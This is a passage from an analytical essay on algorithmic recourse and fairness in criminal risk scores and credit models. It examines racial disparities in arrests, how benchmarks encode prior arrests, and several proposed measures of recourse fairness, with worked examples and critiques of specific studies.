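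Expected counts also leave out luck. Suppose both women commit five acts over five years, and that each act leads to an arrest independently of the others. The chance of having at most one arrest is

$$(1-p)^5 + 5p(1-p)^4$$

which is about 74 percent for Ruth and 34 percent for Dana. Ruth's conduct is right at the permitted average, and she still fails about a quarter of the time. For an 80 percent chance of staying within the limit, Ruth could commit at most four acts in the five years and Dana at most two.

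Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, prove something similar for features that vary continuously. Under mild conditions, the easiest action that wins approval can fail after an arbitrarily small change in the person's features, because it takes her only just past the threshold. They propose recommending actions that still work if her features turn out slightly worse than expected. This is sensible, but it makes recourse harder, and in the example Dana would have to leave even more room for a chance encounter with the police.

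So far, the example assumes that police arrest people only for things they have done. If officers also arrest Dana without cause once every five years on average, her expected count is 1 even when she does nothing wrong. If the average is two, her expected count exceeds the limit whatever she does, and Popoola and Sheppard's conclusion is then true for a recent count as well as a lifetime one.

Dana also risks the court replacing its model during her two and a half years of waiting. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, so a change that leads to approval under one may not under another. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) looks for the smallest change that works for a range of near-equivalent models, and proves that a wider range requires a larger change, which for Dana would mean a longer wait. On the FICO home-equity data, its advice still worked under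 every retrained neural network for all applicants, compared with 83 percent for an older method, but the changes it required were about 13 percent larger.

### How much of the racial gap comes from policing

The example assumes that groups behave the same way but are policed differently. Whether this is realistic depends heavily on the offence. Arrest figures alone can't be used to test the assumption, because they reflect policing as well as conduct, so researchers need a separate measure of who offends.

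For violent crime, victim surveys provide a measure of offending that does not depend on arrests. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compared national arrest figures with a survey that asks victims to describe the offender. Black people made up about 13 percent of the American population and 36 percent of people arrested for serious nonfatal violent crimes, meaning rape, robbery and aggravated assault. Their share of arrests did not differ significantly from the share of offenders whom victims described as Black. On this evidence, unequal arrest decisions explain little of the national racial gap in arrests for these crimes.

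In *Race and the Probability of Arrest*, D'Alessio and Stolzenberg (2003) examined how an offender's race affected the odds of arrest in more than 300,000 violent incidents that police in 17 states recorded in 1999. The odds were about 22 percent higher for white offenders than for Black offenders in robberies, 13 percent higher in aggravated assaults and 9 percent higher in simple assaults. Race made no notable difference in rape cases. The researchers conclude that Black people's higher arrest rate for these crimes mostly reflects greater involvement in reported crime.

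That is strong evidence against the idea that profiling explains the whole gap, but it covers only crimes that reached the police and for which someone could describe the offender. Unequal policing could also explain the lower odds, though it would work in the opposite direction from the one people usually have in mind. If the police put less work into solving robberies of Black victims, and the robbers are often Black too, some Black offenders will have shorter records than their conduct would suggest.

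Drug offences, by contrast, rarely have a victim who calls the police, so arrests depend much more on where officers go and whom they search. The American Civil Liberties Union (2020), in *A Tale of Two Countries*, calculated that Black people were 3.64 times as likely as white people to be arrested for marijuana possession in 2018, although the two groups report similar rates of use in surveys. Similar rates of use don't quite imply a similar risk of arrest, since people may differ in how often they use the drug and whether they do so in public. Mitchell and Caudy (2015), in *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests*, partly addressed this by following a national sample of young people who reported their own behaviour. Differences in drug offending, other offending and neighbourhood left most of the racial gap in drug arrests unexplained.

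The cleanest recent measurement, for speeding, comes from *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal, Brandon and colleagues, 2025). The study used phone location data from more than 200,000 rideshare drivers in Florida to measure their speed without relying on police, victims or the drivers' own accounts. At the same speed, minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to get a ticket. A speeding ticket isn't an arrest, but this is the comparison needed for the example of Ruth and Dana, and the COMPAS data also come from Florida.

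Other studies look at particular steps on the way to an arrest. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2023) tracked the phones of more than 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities. The officers spent more time in Black neighbourhoods, even after the researchers adjusted for population density, social conditions and crime. Roughly half of the racial disparity in arrests was associated with this difference in presence. The association may not be causal, and adjusting for crime is difficult because the police produce much of the crime data.

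Race still seems to affect the chance of arrest once an officer has stopped someone. Kochel, Wilson and Mastrofski (2011), in *Effect of Suspect Race on Officers' Arrest Decisions*, combined 27 datasets on police encounters and estimated that the average chance of arrest was 20 percent for white suspects and 26 percent for Black suspects. The difference remained in studies that controlled for the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the evidence. This average covers many kinds of encounter, so it is consistent with there being no gap, or a reversed one, for robbery.

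If two groups use marijuana equally often but police arrest one of them 3.64 times as often, members of that group would have to use it about a quarter as often to expect the same number of arrests. The assumption of equal conduct and unequal policing fits robbery poorly. A score that adds up prior arrests gives a possession arrest and a robbery arrest the same weight, even though the possession arrest is much better evidence of where the police were.

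Even for robbery, the arrest count may still be downstream of race. Race affects exposure to segregation, poverty and poor schooling, which can affect who commits robbery. Profiling is only one path from race to an arrest record, so a study that finds no profiling does not rule out the others.

### How recourse researchers encode prior arrests

Anyone who tests recourse software on the COMPAS dataset has to decide whether the software may change a defendant's priors. Researchers choose differently, so their success rates measure different things.

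Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) built *CARLA*, a library for comparing recourse methods, and tested 11 of them. For COMPAS, they marked only age, sex and race as immutable, so a method could change anything else the model used, including any count of prior offences. Their models predicted whether COMPAS labelled a person high risk, and a method succeeded if changing the defendant's features led to a more favourable prediction. Most methods succeeded for 99 to 100 percent of defendants.

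Such a rate shows that the model would give a favourable prediction to some altered version of almost every defendant, but not that any defendant could become that version. Many of the successful versions changed age, sex or race, the only three features that the researchers had ruled out changing. On a logistic regression model, a method called CEM-VAE succeeded for every defendant, but its altered versions changed an average of 2.14 of those three features.

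Low success rates in the same benchmark are just as hard to interpret. On the logistic regression, the integer-programming method of Ustun and colleagues found recourse for none of the defendants. Growing Spheres, which samples at random in widening circles around the defendant, found recourse for all of them on the same model and almost never changed a forbidden feature. The zero success rate is therefore probably a result of how the researchers set up the integer-programming method, and is weak evidence about the defendants.

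Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use a causal model of COMPAS with four features: age, race, sex and number of priors. They allow only the number of priors to change, and only to decrease. But a lifetime count can only rise or stay the same, so the change they allow is impossible.

Their measure of effort shows how strange the result is. They express each change in standard deviations, and one standard deviation of priors is 4.74, so erasing about five priors counts as one unit of effort. In their income-prediction experiment on census data, one unit is about 12 extra hours of work a week. Working 12 more hours is hard, but some people can do it, whereas a person can rarely erase a prior.

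In another experiment, on people released from prison in North Carolina, the same paper instead keeps the number of priors fixed. The features a person can change are years of schooling, which can only rise, and the number of prison rule violations, which can only fall. The researchers chose these settings to match earlier work. Fixing the priors is correct, but the count of rule violations has the same problem as an arrest count, because it concerns the past and depends on what prison officers chose to write down.

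A wrong encoding can also affect the model itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose a training penalty for relying on features people can't change, which is a good idea if the labels are right. In the COMPAS experiment, the penalised features are age, race and sex, so the penalty can push the model to rely more on priors. One of their comparison models uses only the supposedly actionable features, which for COMPAS means priors alone. A court that adopted this approach would score defendants entirely on their records, and an audit would count this as making recourse easier.

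A stricter encoding keeps the historical record fixed and lets the software change only what the defendant can still affect. The software then succeeds only if other features can outweigh the record. For Ruth and Dana under the court's original rule, the results range from complete success to complete failure, depending on the encoding.

| What the software may change | Ruth | Dana | Success rate |
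|---|---|---|---|
| Priors, downwards only | erase 1 prior | erase 3 priors | 100% |
| Priors in either direction, and the programme | succeeds | succeeds | 100% |
| The programme only | finish it | nothing works | 50% |
| Priors, upwards only | nothing works | nothing works | 0% |

The third row is the right one for this court. The fourth uses Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' encoding, with the direction in which a lifetime count can move corrected. Their original version measures the share of refused defendants whom the model would approve if their records were cleaner. This helps show how much the record affects the model's decisions, but it doesn't measure recourse.

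The gaps in the public COMPAS file probably encourage these choices. If researchers hold constant everything that a defendant can't change, their software has almost nothing left to recommend. The real score might offer more recourse than these experiments can detect, such as by finding a job, but nobody can check this from the public data.

### Two COMPAS experiments from 2026

Recent research has shifted to whether recourse still works after the model changes, and it largely takes for granted what defendants can change. In *When Bits Break Recourse*, Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026) study quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run. They compute recourse on the full model, then check whether the same action still works on the compressed one.

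On COMPAS, a standard compression method barely changed accuracy, from 68.8 to 68.5 percent, but 17.6 percent of the recourse actions stopped working, and the easiest successful action took an average of 23 percent more effort. With the researchers' own method, only 7.4 percent of actions failed and the effort rose by about 8 percent. This is a real benefit if the action is to finish a treatment programme, because a person could otherwise complete it and still stay in jail because of a rounding error.

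However, the improvement is meaningless if the action is to have fewer priors. The researchers describe protected attributes and age as immutable on COMPAS and allow changes to "a limited subset of actionable covariates". It is unclear from this description whether the subset includes priors. The failure rates don't resolve this, because they measure how often the two models agree about an altered defendant, not whether a person could make those changes.

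Turbal and colleagues avoid unrealistic defendants differently. For COMPAS, their method searches the training data for the nearest real person who would get the favourable prediction from every model in the chosen range. They report that methods of this type always find a valid counterfactual. Each one is plausible in the sense that such a person exists, but Dana can't acquire that person's past, because a defendant with four priors can never become a defendant with one.

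Their method does allow a user to lock features. In their example on the German credit data, the method without locks advised a 44-year-old applicant to become 54 and borrow less. After the researchers locked his age and several other features, including his credit history, the advice was to reduce the loan from 10,127 to 7,073 marks and repay it in about 35 months instead of 48. A borrower can't change his credit history, and the same reasoning would lock a defendant's priors.

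### Separating past arrests from future ones

Simply locking the whole arrest count would be wrong for a court that looks only at recent arrests, because it would hide the recourse that comes with time. Under the closure rule, it would also freeze the defendant's conduct. As with past and present income, the solution is to use separate variables for past and future arrests. For a five-year window, the count after $w$ more years, with $w$ no greater than five, is

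$$C_w = P_w + F_w$$

where $P_w$ is the number of past arrests that are still recent enough to count, and $F_w$ is the number of new arrests. The passage of time lowers $P_w$ on a schedule that nobody can speed up. The defendant's conduct and the decisions of the police together determine $F_w$. Only past conduct is frozen, so software can still recommend a change in what she does next.

This makes the calculation harder, because an auditor would need to know when each arrest happened and estimate how likely the police are to arrest this particular person in future. The studies above give only averages over groups and offences. The auditor would also have to set a deadline for meeting the rule. If Ruth and Dana both stop offending, and the police make no mistaken arrests, Ruth's expected count meets the five-year rule today, but Dana's will take another two and a half years. With a one-year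 deadline, the auditor would find recourse only for Ruth, and with a three-year deadline, for both.

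## Measuring whether recourse is equally hard for different groups

Ruth and Dana are only two people, but an auditor of a real model has to compare thousands, and so needs to measure how hard recourse is for each group. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues proposed the first such measure in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (2019). They consider recourse good in its own right, separate from non-discrimination, but object to systems that give one group only "token recourse" while covertly discriminating. They also reject the complaint that equalising recourse lowers the standard for disadvantaged people.

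### Three measures

Gupta and colleagues start with $r_{\text{dist}}$, the distance from a refused person to their nearest counterfactual, and average it over the refused members of each group. Writing $G_a^-$ for the refused members of group $a$ and $\bar r$ for the average, the measure is the largest difference between any two groups:

$$\Delta_{\text{dist}} = \max_{a,\,a'} \left|\, \bar r_{\text{dist}}(G_a^-) - \bar r_{\text{dist}}(G_{a'}^-) \,\right|$$

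A value of zero means that refused people are, on average, equally far from approval in every group.

This distance ignores the effects of one feature on another. Von Kügelgen and colleagues replace it with the cost of the cheapest action that works once those effects have spread:

$$r_{\text{cost}}(v) = \min_{\theta}\ c(\theta; v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(v_\theta) = \text{approve}$$

Here $v$ lists the person's features and protected attribute, $c$ is the cost of action $\theta$, and $v_\theta$ is the value the causal model predicts for $v$ after the action. The group measure $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ has the same form as $\Delta_{\text{dist}}$, with this cost in place of the distance.

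$\Delta_{\text{dist}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ can differ for the lender who requires salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000. Suppose two applicants each earn $75,000 and have $25,000 in savings, and their only option is to earn more. One saves 30 percent of any extra pay. The other pays higher rent and saves 5 percent. They are equally far from approval, but the first needs a raise of $10,000 and the second a raise of $20,000. If each is typical of a group, $\Delta_{\text{dist}}$ is zero but $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ is nonzero.

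Von Kügelgen and colleagues also propose an individual measure, which compares each person's cost with that of their counterfactual twin:

$$\Delta_{\text{ind}} = \max_{v,\,a} \left|\, r_{\text{cost}}(v) - r_{\text{cost}}(v_a) \,\right|$$

Here $v_a$ is the person's twin in group $a$. Because the formula takes the largest difference in the data, a single person can determine the result.

### Fair predictions with unequal recourse

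A model can pass the usual fairness tests and still make recourse harder for one group. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the example of a credit-card issuer that approves everyone with above-average income. Suppose these are exactly the people who would repay, and two groups have the same average income. Income follows a bell curve in both groups, with variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second.

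The model makes no mistakes and approves half of each group, so approval rates, error rates and the reliability of the predictions are all equal. But refused members of the second group are further below the cutoff on average. With a normal distribution and the cutoff at the mean, the average shortfall is the standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second, so the average shortfalls are about 0.80 and 1.60. If one unit is $10,000, the average refused applicant needs about $8,000 more in the first group and $16,000 more in the second. Moving the cutoff wouldn't remove this gap, because the more varied group has the larger average shortfall at any cutoff.

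The individual measure also detects the difference. In the causal model, a person's distance from the average income is their individual term multiplied by 1 or 2, depending on their group. A refused applicant's twin is therefore also refused, but is either twice or half as far from approval.

The example assumes that an extra dollar takes the same effort in both groups. If incomes in the second group vary more because its members can change theirs more easily, the same effort might raise their incomes twice as much, and the unfairness would disappear. The auditor has to decide which assumption to make when choosing the cost function.

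### Equal averages with unequal treatment

Group averages can also be equal when the model treats every individual unequally. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove this with two coin flips, which an invented workplace makes easier to picture. A manager gives good ratings to assertive men and to unassertive women, and half of each sex is assertive. Let $U$ be 1 for an assertive person and 0 otherwise. The rating is

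$$X = \begin{cases} U & \text{for men} \\ 1 - U & \text{for women} \end{cases}$$

and the model approves people for promotion if $X = 1$.

The promotion rule approves half of the men and half of the women, and everyone it refuses is one step from a good rating, so both group measures are zero. But everyone it refuses would have been promoted if they had the same manner and were of the other gender. The group measures don't detect this because the bias against assertive women cancels out the bias against unassertive men.

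The researchers also used simulations to test whether narrowing one gap narrows the others. In the simplest dataset, features did not affect one another and a linear rule determined the outcomes. On this dataset, Gupta and colleagues' training method reduced the distance gap from 0.96 to 0.04, but the gap in causal cost fell only from 0.40 to 0.28, and the largest individual gap only from 1.63 to 1.36. Accuracy dropped from 86.5 to 68.1 percent, although Gupta and colleagues had reported that their method maintained it. Allowing curved decision boundaries restored accuracy to 86.4 percent on this dataset, but accuracy with curved boundaries was only 60.5 and 57.6 percent on two others.

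Von Kügelgen and colleagues also conclude from the simulations that equal individual treatment doesn't ensure equal group averages. One model, which used only information that the protected attribute does not affect, had an individual gap of zero but a group cost gap of 0.90. These two results can't both hold for a whole population in their setup. Each refused person has a refused twin with the same cost, and because group membership is independent of everyone's individual terms, people like that twin are just as common in the other group. The 0.90 gap must come from something else, such as the samples of 50 people per group or the coarse search for actions.

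### The census case study

The same researchers applied all three measures to the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark of more than 45,000 American census records for predicting high income. Their model did not take sex, age or nationality as inputs and was 78.4 percent accurate. They divided people into eight groups by sex, whether they were at least 38, and whether they were US nationals. From each group they drew ten people with an unfavourable prediction and searched for the easiest action for each person and their seven twins.

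The largest gap between groups was 0.89 by distance and 33.32 by causal cost. A person's cost differed from that of their twins by 24.32 on average. The largest difference was 61.53, for an older woman who was not a US national and worked 25 hours a week without pay. The table gives the main change recommended to her and to each twin, with its cost.

| | US national | Not a US national |
|---|---|---|
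| Younger man | professional degree, 6.2 | 92 hours a week, 64.2 |
| Older man | professional degree, 5.5 | 92 hours a week, 61.7 |
| Younger woman | 92 hours a week, 64.7 | 92 hours a week, 68.0 |
| Older woman | professional degree, 6.4 | 92 hours a week, 67.0 (the actual person) |

These costs depend heavily on the units. Going from 25 to 92 hours a week has a cost of 67.0, so each weekly hour counts as one unit. A professional degree has a cost of about 6, the same as working six more hours a week. The table shows that the model and the fitted equations lead to different advice for people who differ only in protected attributes and the effects of those attributes, but the figure of 61.53 mostly reflects the low cost assigned to a degree.

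The largest gap in distance was between older men who were US nationals and older women who were not, while the largest gap in causal cost was between older women who were and were not US nationals. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the causal relations between features, which only causal cost takes into account. The distance measure also lets every feature change, whereas the search for actions held marital status fixed. The units matter too, because a group's average causal cost depends mainly on how many of its members were advised to work 92 hours.

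With ten people per group, switching one person from the degree to the 92-hour week raises the group's average by about 6, so five or six such switches could account for the gap of 33.32. The researchers call the study preliminary and acknowledge that they can't certify that the recommended actions would work. They took the causal graph from earlier work and estimated the equations with neural networks.

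### People whom the average leaves out

Under the court's original rule, no action would free Dana, so an average of the effort recourse takes would leave her out. Suppose each group has 100 refused defendants and the treatment programme is the only available action. It would free 90 people in Ruth's group and 10 in Dana's. Everyone who has recourse needs one programme, so the gap in average effort between the groups is zero.

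Boxer and Neill (2025), in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, found the same problem in a simulation of mortgage lending. They trained a model to make few errors and to equalise average recourse costs between men and women, which left a cost gap of only 0.011. But among refused applicants who deserved a mortgage, the share with any recourse was 24 percent lower for women than for men, and among those who didn't deserve one, it was 30 percent lower.

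In another test, models predicted which law students would do better than average in their first year. With a model trained only for accuracy, the share of refused students who had recourse differed by 51 percentage points between Black and white students. Training a model to equalize the effort that recourse required increased the difference to 93 points, so nearly every refused student in one group had recourse and almost none in the other did.

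However, these models predicted poorly. Guessing gives an average error rate of 0.5 across the two outcomes, while the mortgage models averaged 0.50 to 0.51 and the law-school models 0.41 to 0.45. The results show that equal costs can coexist with very unequal access, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens with a useful model.

Boxer and Neill propose a burden score that includes everyone:

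$$b(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if approved} \\[4pt] \dfrac{e^{c/\lambda} - 1}{e^{c/\lambda} + 1} & \text{if refused, with a cheapest action of cost } c \\[8pt] 1 & \text{if refused, with no recourse} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\lambda$ determines how quickly burden rises with cost. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an action with a cost of 0.1 has a burden of 0.46, and one with a cost of 0.3 has a burden of 0.91. Recourse with a very high cost therefore counts almost the same as no recourse, which seems right, though someone has to decide what counts as very high. When models were trained to reduce burden and differences in burden, at least 99 percent of refused people had recourse in all three datasets.

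They also object to the absolute value in $\Delta_{\text{ind}}$ because it treats an advantage over one's twin the same as a disadvantage. In a sample of 20 men and 20 women from the mortgage simulation, every man whose result differed from his twin's was better off than his twin, and every such woman was worse off than hers. Boxer and Neill instead count only the amount by which a person's burden exceeds the twin's.

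They also criticize $\Delta_{\text{ind}}$ for leaving out anyone whose twin the model would approve. The version they compute does leave these people out, but von Kügelgen and colleagues include them by giving an approved twin a cost of zero. Neither version handles a twin who has no recourse.

### Social burden

Averages over refused people also ignore how many people the model refuses. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, imagine two groups of equal size in which the model refuses 1,000 people from one and 100 from the other. If the average cost is the same, the usual measure finds nothing wrong. They therefore multiply the average cost in group $s$ by the group's refusal rate:

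$$C_s = \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid \text{refused}, s] \times P(\text{refused} \mid s)$$

They then narrow this to people whom the model should have approved, an idea they take from earlier work by Milli and colleagues. The result is the group's social burden:

$$B_s = \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid \text{qualified, refused}, s] \times P(\text{refused} \mid \text{qualified}, s)$$

For example, suppose a lender wrongly refuses 10 percent of qualified applicants in one group and 40 percent in another, and each wrongly refused applicant needs $2,000 more in savings to be approved. The average cost to these applicants is the same in both groups, but the social burden is $200 per qualified applicant in the first group and $800 in the second.

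Barrainkua and colleagues also warn against relying on gaps, since a model can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off. They recommend reporting the worst-off group's burden as well. In one experiment on the Adult data, they retrained a neural network to give more weight to qualified people with high recourse costs. The worst-off racial group's burden fell from 4.56 to 3.01, but the gap between groups grew from 0.03 to 0.85. Every group's burden was lower after retraining, but an auditor who looked only at gaps would choose the original model.

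The researchers also tried a standard correction that equalises the approval rate of qualified people across groups. It increased the worst-off group's burden in eight of nine settings. In six of the nine, the reported approval rates for qualified people were equal only because they were zero in every group. Results varied widely between runs, so the correction's average effects are uncertain.

Social burden is difficult to measure for criminal risk scores because the auditor has to know who was qualified, meaning who would not have reoffended, and the usual data record only new arrests. If police arrest Dana without cause, she appears in the data as a reoffender, and the auditor leaves her out when calculating her group's social burden.

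One of Popoola and Sheppard's five axioms for fair explanations is actionability symmetry, which requires average recourse cost to be about equal across groups. Their formula doesn't specify whom to average over. If the average covers the whole group and approved people have a cost of zero, the axiom requires equal values of $C_s$. But Popoola and Sheppard say that existing measures such as Gupta and colleagues' put the axiom into practice, and those measures average only over refused people. In the example with 1,000 and 100 refusals, the axiom holds if the average covers only refused people but fails if it covers the whole group. Averaging over the whole group is better, because a group that the model refuses ten times as often has to make far more effort in total.

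### Whether fairer predictions bring fairer recourse

Many lenders already test their predictions for fairness, so it would help them if fixing the predictions also fixed recourse. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (November 2026) tests whether it does, using five datasets, three types of model, three ways of searching for counterfactuals and three corrections to the training data. It evaluates 3,357 counterfactuals by distance, number of features changed, and how far past the threshold they landed.

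Fairer predictions did not reliably make recourse fairer. One correction gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome. On the FICO home-equity data, it equalised the rates at which a linear model approved qualified people with long and short credit histories. But across all datasets, the average distance gap rose from 0.0076 without correction to 0.0121 with it. The difference between corrections was statistically significant for distance, though a change of 0.0045 is small on a scale from 0 to 1.

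The researchers favour another correction, which duplicates or removes people near the decision boundary. They report that it reduced the gaps in the number of features changed and in how far past the threshold people landed, but they found no significant difference between corrections on either measure. On the Adult data, the correction brought overall approval rates for men and women close together, but the models then approved qualified women at 1.61 to 1.77 times the rate of qualified men, above the study's limit of 1.25 for a fair ratio. The uncorrected models were within that limit.

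The search method also affected the measured gaps. A method that looks for the nearest approved person in the training data tended to recommend larger changes to disadvantaged groups, while a method that can construct new profiles had gaps close to zero. In an audit, the first method can make a group with few approved members in the data appear far from approval when the model would accept a much smaller change. But if the lender gives people advice based on that method, those who follow it do have to make the larger changes.

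The study records a gap only when the disadvantaged group is worse off, and records zero otherwise, so random variation produces positive gaps on average even when the groups are equal. This is a particular problem for the German credit data, where only 14 people in one group were refused. The study does not compare racial groups in any of its five datasets.

Every person in the study had a counterfactual that would win approval. The researchers see this as protection against bias from missing cases, but it probably reflects how few limits they placed on the search. Using stricter limits, Kothari and colleagues found many people without recourse in the FICO data.

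### Comparing a person with a twin of another race

Some researchers doubt that "the same person with another race" describes anyone. If they are right, this would undermine the individual measures. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) set out this objection in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, citing Hu and Kohler-Hausmann among others as sources. An intervention on a variable assumes that the variable is modular, meaning that someone could change it without altering the equations for the other variables, and vice versa. Salary is plausibly modular, since an employer can raise it without altering how people save. Race may not be, because categories such as race, ethnicity, birthplace and social class partly define one another.

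For example, if Dana's accent and neighbourhood are effects of her race, her twin of another race would have different ones. But if they are part of what it means for others to see her as Black, race is not a separate variable that can be changed first. The group measures avoid this problem because they need only a record of each person's race.

Bynum and colleagues respond by leaving race as it is. They use backtracking counterfactuals, which keep all the equations unchanged and vary the starting conditions instead. The calculation has three steps.

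1. **Choose the alternatives.** Decide which other values of the person's individual terms are possible. Terms that she can't change keep their actual values.
2. **Keep those that succeed.** Select the alternatives that would have led to the favourable decision.
3. **Work out the features.** Put the selected values through the original equations to find what she would have been like.

The auditor then measures effort as the distance between her actual position and these successful alternatives:

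$$\text{effort} = L\big(s,\ P(S^{*} \mid \text{approved in the alternative, refused in fact}, x, a)\big)$$

Here $s$ holds the current values of the features that represent her opportunities, $S^{*}$ holds their values in the alternatives, and $L$ is a distance that the auditor chooses.

In the paper's example, an employer hires everyone from the majority group but only qualified people from the minority. Every successful alternative for a minority applicant has good qualifications, while those for a majority applicant can have any level of qualification. Comparing the two sets reveals the discrimination without changing anyone's group.

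The method also works on the promotion example, if people can change their manner. Men can be promoted only if they are assertive and women only if they are unassertive, so the two sexes have different opportunities. The effort measure would not detect this, because a refused man and a refused woman each have to make one change of the same size.

Effort in this sense also differs from recourse cost, since it depends on all the successful alternatives and not just the easiest one. Suppose qualification scores follow a standard normal distribution and the employer requires a score above zero. An applicant who scores −0.1 needs to gain only slightly more than 0.1. But if every score is a possible alternative, the successful ones average 0.80, which is 0.90 above the applicant's.

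A model can fail these tests because of inequality that existed before it made any decision. In an experiment on law-school data, Bynum and colleagues divided students into a racial majority and a racial minority, and compared each student's opportunities with those of a racial group as a whole. Even a model that decided at random failed when they counted entrance exam scores as part of a student's opportunities, because scores already differed by race, but it passed when they counted only the individual terms behind scores and grades. The auditor must therefore decide which existing differences count as unfair.

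Backtracking also leaves unanswered Dana's main question of whether she would have had recourse if the police had treated her as they treated Ruth. Answering it requires a counterfactual, but a narrower one than giving her another race from birth. Her conduct stays the same, and only how officers respond to her changes.

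## Removing features downstream of the protected attribute

If race affects none of a model's inputs, changing a person's race can't change the model's decision about her. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that it can't change the cost of her recourse either, as long as race doesn't affect which actions she can take or the cost of those actions. A developer can therefore give each person and her counterfactual twin equal recourse by removing the protected attribute and everything downstream of it. But this can also remove the features that people are able to change.

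### Why the guarantee holds

The result requires that the model use only features that are neither the protected attribute nor its descendants, and that each person have the same feasible actions as her twin, at the same costs. The proof has three steps.

1. **The twin starts with the same inputs.** The twin has the same individual terms and differs only in race and in whatever is downstream of race. None of the model's inputs is downstream of race, so the two have identical inputs.
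2. **Every action changes their inputs in the same way.** The causes of a non-descendant are also non-descendants, since otherwise race would reach the feature through them. Race therefore appears nowhere in the equations behind the inputs, and an action on a non-descendant has the same effect for both people. An action on a feature downstream of race changes only that feature and its own descendants, so it leaves both sets of inputs as they were.
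3. **The same actions succeed.** After any given action, the model makes the same decision about both people. They have the same actions at the same costs, so the cheapest successful action costs them the same.

To remove features downstream of the protected attribute, a developer needs only the causal graph, not the equations. But if no action would get a person approved, none would work for her counterfactual twin (the same person with a different protected attribute), so a model that gives nobody recourse also passes the fairness test.

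### How discrimination breaks the second assumption

Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption can fail, for instance if the law bars a group from a job or something discourages its members from seeking a certificate. The court that judges Ruth and Dana could have the same problem. Suppose it drops prior arrests and scores defendants only on whether they have finished a new treatment programme. Nobody has finished it yet, so race has had no effect on this feature. But if the programme admits only people with jobs, and employers turn Dana away because of her race, she can't enrol even though her twin can.

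Policing can break the assumption by making recourse harder. Suppose the programme lasts a year and expels anyone the police arrest. If both women commit one arrestable act during the year, Ruth has an 80 percent chance of finishing and Dana a 60 percent chance. Dana would have to offend about half as often as Ruth to have the same chance.

Finishing the programme is downstream of race, because race affects hiring and arrests, which affect who finishes. If the causal graph included hiring and arrests, the feature would be excluded from the start. But few features would remain under such a graph, because the groups will eventually differ on any feature that discrimination makes harder for one of them to change.

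### The cost in accuracy

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the approach on 500 simulated people with a protected attribute $A$, equal to 1 or −1, and three features:

$$X_1 := 0.5A + U_1, \qquad X_2 := U_2, \qquad X_3 := 0.5(A + X_1 - X_2) + U_3$$

The chance of a good outcome rises with $X_1 - X_2 + X_3$. Only $X_2$ is unaffected by the protected attribute. The researchers trained one logistic regression on all three features and another on $X_2$ alone. They trained a third on $X_2$ and the individual terms $U_1$ and $U_3$, which replaced the two downstream features.

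| Inputs | Accuracy | Largest individual gap | Group cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | 89.5% | 2.11 | 0.57 |
| $X_2$ | 67.3% | 0 | 0.18 |
| $X_2, U_1, U_3$ | 89.5% | 0 | 0.77 |

Both restricted models have an individual gap of zero, as the proof implies. Using only $X_2$ makes the model much less accurate. On the researchers' five other simulated datasets, the equivalent model was right 58 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 87 to 91 percent for the model with all three features.

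The third model appears to solve the problem, since it matches the accuracy of the first. The researchers call its accuracy an upper bound, because they gave it the true individual terms, which a real lender would have to infer. But 89.5 percent is too high even for an upper bound. Substituting the equations into one another gives

$$X_1 - X_2 + X_3 = 1.25A + 1.5U_1 - 1.5X_2 + U_3$$

The third model's inputs include every part of this sum except $1.25A$. Given the published equations, the best possible accuracy is about 90 percent with all three features, 68 percent with $X_2$ alone and 80 percent with the third model's inputs. The first two figures agree with the experiment, but the third is almost ten points below the reported result.

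The individual terms that the researchers supplied may have carried some information about the protected attribute, which would also explain the group cost gap of 0.77. If the inputs were independent of the attribute, samples of 50 people per group would rarely produce a gap above 0.4. Based on the corrected figure, individual terms recover a little over half of the lost accuracy.

Some loss is unavoidable when the protected attribute affects the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, split the loss by causal path, using a linear example. Let the attribute $A$ be 0 or 1, let it shift a feature $W$ by $\beta$, and let each unit of $W$ shift the outcome by $\gamma$. If $A$ has no other effect on the outcome, removing $W$ from their model increases the average squared error by

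$$\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\beta^2 + \gamma^2\sigma_w^2$$

The first term comes from the attribute's effect on $W$. The second comes from the variation in $W$ within each group, $\sigma_w^2$. If $W$ is the number of priors, removing it discards both the racial difference in records and all the differences between people of the same race. Replacing $W$ with its individual term, $W - \beta A$, discards only the racial difference.

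In criminal justice, even that first part may overstate the harm. Plecko and Bareinboim found a racial gap of 8.5 points in recorded reoffending in the COMPAS data, and attributed about 4 points to offence history and the current charge. But the data count only new arrests as reoffending, so closer policing raises both Dana's earlier count and her chance of being recorded as a reoffender. A model that ignores the effect of policing on her record will predict her arrests less accurately, but not necessarily her crimes.

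### Equal recourse can mean less recourse

The third model also removes most of the ways a person can improve her score. The causal calculation keeps her individual terms fixed when she acts, so raising $X_1$ changes neither $U_1$ nor her score. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore treat all three features as actionable under the first model, but only $X_2$ under the other two.

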